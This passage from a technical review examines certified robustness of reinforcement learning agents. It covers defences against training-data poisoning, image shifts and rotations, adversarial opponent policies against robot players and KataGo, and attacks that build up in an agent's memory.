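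| Task | Mean threshold, 30 parts | Mean threshold, 50 parts | Score, single policy | Score, 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.90 | 16.78 | 12.00 | 10.95 |
| Breakout | 1.08 | 2.07 | 97.60 | 60.25 |
| Motorway | 4.38 | 7.16 | 28.90 | 29.05 |

In Freeway, the agent moves forward at most steps, so the policies usually agree. In Breakout, the paddle has to change direction often, and a wrong move is especially harmful when the ball is close. Breakout scores also varied widely between runs, so the fall from 97.60 to 60.25 is only a rough estimate of how much voting lowers the score.

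Two other versions of *COPA* add up votes over several recent states, on the assumption that the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. With a window of four states, this raised the mean threshold on Freeway slightly, to 17.16. On the motorway task, where the agent has to react quickly, it lowered the threshold to 6.27 and cut the score from 29.05 to 13.43.

With 50 votes, no threshold can exceed 25, however large the dataset is. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, so the highest possible threshold covers about 0.02% of them. Dividing the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy with less training data.

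*COPA* assumes that the agent observes the true state at test time, but we can extend the vote count to cover both attacks. Suppose that 30 of the 35 policies that vote to brake have a robustness radius larger than the attacker's budget in that state. A false observation leaves at least those 30 votes unchanged. Four poisoned trajectories can then reduce the vote to 26 against 24, so the agent still brakes under both attacks. A fifth could produce a tie. This calculation requires a certified robustness radius for each policy, but it makes no assumption about how the poisoned policies respond to false observations.

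### Certificates from noisy training

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead of separate parts. This technique, originally meant to protect people whose records are in a dataset, adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Because the noise makes training random, the guarantee limits how much poisoning can change the probability of learning any given policy.

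In the simplest form of differential privacy, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. Suppose this factor is e^0.05, or about 1.05, and that training produces a policy that prefers to brake with probability 0.9 and one that prefers to accelerate with probability 0.1. After 21 changes, the first probability is still at least 0.9 × e^(−1.05) ≈ 0.31, and the second is at most 0.1 × e^(1.05) ≈ 0.29. Braking remains the more likely choice, so the certificate covers 21 changes, but it does not cover 22 because the two limits cross.

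Liu and colleagues estimate these probabilities by training 50 policies with different noise and counting their choices. Their guarantees therefore hold with a stated confidence, 99.9% in the experiments, whereas those of *COPA* are certain. Liu and colleagues provide separate certificates for two kinds of attack. An attacker who interferes during data collection can affect everything that follows in an episode, so the first certificate counts whole trajectories. An attacker who edits the finished dataset can alter single steps, so the second counts transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state).

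The table shows how many poisoned trajectories the agents tolerated on average, again with deep Q-networks. Liu and colleagues also ran *COPA* with 50 parts on their own data.

| Game | Training | Score without poisoning | Mean number of trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | no certificate |
| Freeway | *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
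| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | no certificate |
| Breakout | *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, the noisy method tolerates almost six times as many poisoned trajectories as *COPA* on Freeway, but only about 15% more on Breakout. The paper's headline figure, a certified radius five times larger, refers to the highest threshold in an episode, not the average. Altering a trajectory counts as one change under the 2025 definition but as two in *COPA*, so the noisy method's advantage is somewhat larger than the table shows.

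The results for *COPA* differ considerably between the two papers. On Freeway, its mean threshold was 16.78 in the original tests and 10.1 in the later ones. One likely reason is that the later dataset was smaller. It had 976 trajectories, so each of the 50 policies learned from about 20 of them, compared with about 2,400 in the original. On Breakout, however, the mean threshold rose from 2.07 to 6.6 even though the later dataset was also much smaller.

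Liu and colleagues also certify the expected return. In the simplified example, each change to the data lowers the guaranteed return by a factor of e^0.05, so the guarantee stays above half the original return for up to 13 changes. Their method also works for continuous actions, and they applied it to a simulated running robot. *COPA* can also certify a return, but only for a particular episode in a deterministic environment with few possible actions.

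They report that their method guarantees at least half the original return on Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The first figure is about 900 times the second, but the two don't seem to be percentages of the same dataset. In a set of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the figure for *COPA* must come from the original set of 121,892. 0.008% of that set is about 10 trajectories and 7.17% of 976 is about 70, so the new method tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories. Even this comparison is rough, because *COPA* certified the return of an episode cut off after 400 steps, while the new method certifies the expected return over full episodes.

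There appears to be no direct successor from 2026 that certifies single actions against poisoning. The closest recent work, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), examines when an attacker can succeed by altering rewards in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

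## Attacks that a distance between observations does not capture

A robustness radius protects against an attacker only if the false observations useful to the attacker are close to the true one in the chosen norm. Faint pixel noise meets this condition. A small rotation of the image does not, because it looks trivial to a person but is large in the norm. An attack that changes the environment instead of the sensor reading also fails to meet it. For agents with memory, the definition also leaves out the effect of earlier false observations.

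### Shifts, rotations and changes of brightness

Suppose a game shows a white bar, ten pixels tall and two wide, on a black background. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, ten pixels turn black and ten others turn white. A person would barely notice this change, but its ℓ∞ size is 1 and its ℓ2 size is √20 ≈ 4.5. Faint noise of 1/255 on every pixel has an ℓ2 size of only 0.33. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would cover the shift, but it would also permit every other image, including a blank one.

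Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes of this kind on agents for five Atari games. The changes included shifts of one or two pixels, rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees, slight perspective distortion, blurring, compression artefacts, and changes in brightness and contrast. None requires knowledge of the agent. For comparison, Korkmaz ran an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, in a chosen norm, that changes a particular agent's action.

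The table shows what share of its possible loss each agent suffered, averaged over ten runs, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Game | Norm-based attack | Rotation | Shift | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.635 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
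| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.581 | 0.623 | 0.624 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the tailored attack. The larger differences on JamesBond are uncertain, because results there varied widely between runs.

Korkmaz measured how visible the changes were with a perceptual distance, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to the original and changed pictures. On Pong, the perspective distortion had a distance of 0.014, against 0.613 for the norm-based attack. However, the simple changes weren't always less visible. On BankHeist, blurring had a distance of 0.167, against 0.066 for the norm-based attack. One setting for Riverraid multiplied each pixel's brightness by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is a large change that turns every pixel darker than 115 black. The small shifts and rotations are better evidence that a norm can fail to capture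 changes a person would ignore.

### Do certified agents cope worse?

Korkmaz also tested agents trained with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a close relative of SA-DQN, and concluded that ordinary training produces more robust agents. The evidence for this is mixed. On BankHeist and Pong, at the settings used for the ordinary agents, most of the changes ruined the performance of all three kinds of agent. The largest difference favoured adversarial training. On BankHeist, blurring caused 98% of the maximum possible loss for the ordinary agent but only 0.3% for the SA-DDQN agent.

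The conclusion rests on a second test, which varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made the adversarially trained agent lose nearly all its performance but hardly affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz suggests that training against fine-grained noise makes an agent more vulnerable to other kinds of change, such as those that affect the whole image evenly.

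The ℓ∞ norm does capture this brightness change. Adding 3.1 to every pixel is a perturbation of 3.1/255, about three times the 1/255 budget in Zhang and colleagues' certificates, so their proofs are still correct but don't cover it. The ordinary agent's success doesn't imply a large radius, because uniform brightening is only one direction of perturbation and not necessarily the worst. An agent with a larger radius can therefore be less resistant to one natural change than an agent with a smaller radius.

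### Opponents who create real but unfamiliar states

An attacker who cannot tamper with an agent's sensors may still be able to influence what the agent observes by acting in its environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied two-player games between simulated robots in which the attacker controls one player. The other player, the victim, observes the true state and follows a fixed policy. Because that policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and train an opponent against it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Training the opponent took less than 3% as many time steps as training the victims.

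In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a line. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually failed to reach the line. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
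| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result, because a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

The method was less reliable in games that the adversary would lose by falling. In a sumo game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the kneeling adversary beat two other victims less often than normal opponents did. Training a victim further against one adversary protected it from that adversary, but a new round of the attack found another. The new adversary did physically interfere with the victim, which suggests that repeating the attack and the training might remove some weaknesses.

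### Superhuman Go programs

These simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger agent might have resisted the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

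The most successful adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Even amateurs can beat the adversary. A human expert learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

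KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others: training the program through nine rounds of attack and defence, and building a new program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. They then attacked each program with an adversary trained against it.

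| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One further adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any fixed adversary also took little computing power. But all the adversaries in the table still won by capturing rings, using variations that a person would easily recognise as the same trick.

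### What the radius means when the observation is true

Sun and colleagues argue that the perturbation in the attack of Gleave and colleagues "still happens in the input states". The test with the unseen blocker partly supports them, since it shows that the harm passes through the observation. But the agent observes the true state, so in the notation used for evasion ν(s) = s, and the perturbation has size 0, which is within every budget. The guarantee that no perturbation smaller than ρ changes the action still holds, but it offers no protection against this attack. The proof for the trajectory radius fails because it assumes that the attacker alters only observations, whereas an opponent alters the states themselves.

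One could instead measure the distance from the state that a normal opponent would have produced. That distance is large between a standing and a lying blocker, and a good runner should often respond differently to the two, so requiring the same action in both cases would be a mistake. The runner that doesn't see the blocker meets this requirement, because the blocker's position can't affect its actions. It is almost immune to the adversary, but its losses to the normal blocker rise from 47% to 78%.

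An agent can have a large radius and still fail this way. Suppose a runner falls over whenever the blocker is on the ground, regardless of how the blocker's limbs are positioned. Small errors in the observed position don't change the runner's actions, so a certificate would prove that it makes the same mistake despite those errors.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the distinction between false observations and real opponents. It tested CAMP, the training method that raises certified returns under observation attacks, and reports that CAMP "cannot affect" attacks by adversarial policies. PATROL, a defence that trains against adversaries, did work, but only with one victim and one adversary in a zero-sum game, and with prior knowledge of the adversary.

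The radius still matters if an attacker can both act in the environment and falsify observations. The attacker can steer the agent towards a state with a small radius and alter the observation there. A low quantile of the radius over ordinary episodes doesn't bound this risk, because the attacker influences which states occur.

Tseng and colleagues propose other measures of robustness for such agents. One is the computing power needed to train an adversary that defeats the agent. This resembles a robustness radius, with computing power as the attacker's effort, but unlike the radius it depends on the method of attack, so a more efficient method could lower it. By another of their criteria, an agent is robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. This criterion ignores harmless changes of action but requires a human standard for comparison.

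### Agents with memory

Definition 4 treats the policy as a function of the current state alone. Schott and colleagues note that an agent with only partial information usually bases its actions on the whole history of observations. An attacker can then alter many observations slightly and let the effects build up in the agent's memory.

Suppose an agent stores a number m. At each step it multiplies m by 0.9, adds the new reading, and takes action 1 if the result is above 0 and action 2 otherwise. If the true reading is always 0.05, m settles at 0.5. To change the action through the current reading alone, an attacker has to lower that reading by 0.5. If the attacker also lowers earlier readings, a much smaller change to each reading is enough.

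| Successive readings altered | Change needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.057 |
| No limit | just over 0.050 |

In an undisturbed episode, the radius for the current reading is 0.5 at every step once m has settled. But an attacker with a budget of 0.06 per step succeeds at the eighteenth altered reading. The trajectory guarantee fails because the altered readings change the agent's memory before they change any of its actions.

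The remedy is to treat the whole history as the input:

ρ(π, s₁, …, sₜ) = inf { ε : some š₁, …, šₜ, each within ε of the true state, has π(š₁, …, šₜ) ≠ π(s₁, …, sₜ) }

This history radius cannot exceed the radius for the current observation, because the attacker may leave the earlier observations unchanged. In the example, the history radius falls towards 0.05 as the history grows. If the attacker's budget is below this radius at every step of an episode, the trajectory proof applies with histories in place of states. To handle accumulation, Policy Smoothing instead limits the attacker's total budget for the episode.

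The original definition is adequate for Atari agents that receive the last four frames, as long as all four count as the observation. Longer memories are harder to certify. In the example, each past error shrinks by a tenth per step, so the total error in m is at most ten times the budget. A neural network's memory follows no such simple rule, and the errors of interval bounds can build up from step to step as they do from layer to layer. Gleave and colleagues used victims with a trained memory of this kind in three of their four games. Their attacks worked against several of these victims, but the experiments don't show how much the memory contributed.

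### Replacing the norm

A defender of the radius can reply that a narrow measure is valuable because researchers can prove it and compare it between agents. Researchers can also replace the norm ball with any other set of permitted false observations, because the trajectory proof requires only that the agent take the same action for every observation in the set.

Many simple image changes have few enough variants to test them all. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction produce 24 altered images, and running the policy network on all 24 either finds one that changes the agent's action or proves that none does. Allowing brightness changes of up to 20 whole steps as well brings the total to 1,024 images per state, which is still practical. To cover faint noise too, one can compute interval bounds around each shifted image. Rotations are harder because the angle varies continuously, so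 a proof must also cover the angles between those tested.

A perceptual distance would cover more kinds of change at once, but it is much less convenient for proofs because it depends on a second neural network and the images within a given perceptual distance don't form a simple region. Certificates for different sets of allowed changes are also not comparable. A proof against shifts of two pixels doesn't establish robustness to noise of 1/255, so researchers would have to agree on a few standard sets.

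In Go, the natural distance between two positions is the number of stones by which they differ. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows an attacker to add one or two "meaningless" stones to a position. A stone is meaningless if, by the estimate of a stronger program called the examiner, it changes the chance of winning no more than passing would. The attack succeeds only if the agent's new move is clearly worse by the examiner's estimate, so switches between good moves don't count.

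In 58% of the recorded games tested, adding two such stones made KataGo play a losing move when it ran 50 simulations per move, so the smallest radius along each of those games is at most two stones. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked led to an obviously inferior move. The distance also allows exact proofs in principle, because there are at most 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to add one black and one white stone to the board. However, errors by the examiner would make the set of permitted positions unreliable.

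Wang and colleagues object that this attack is unrealistic. KataGo also receives the recent moves, so an added stone appears to be a poor move that KataGo chose itself, and an attacker who could force such a move could make KataGo resign instead. This objection concerns what an attacker can do, so the stone count still shows how easily irrelevant details can mislead the program.

When the attacker is an opponent who acts within the rules, the set of permitted attacks has to contain behaviours instead of observations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which studies programs that generate chess moves, not reinforcement learning agents, lets the attacker play any legal move and counts an illegal reply from the program as a failure. This approach needs no distance between observations, and a computer can check every failure.

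Cooperative tasks need a tighter limit on adversaries, because an unrestricted partner can sabotage the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore permits only adversaries whose behaviour would be optimal with some possible partner. Its method searches for adversaries in this set that expose an agent's weaknesses and trains the agent to overcome them, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that no harmful partner exists.
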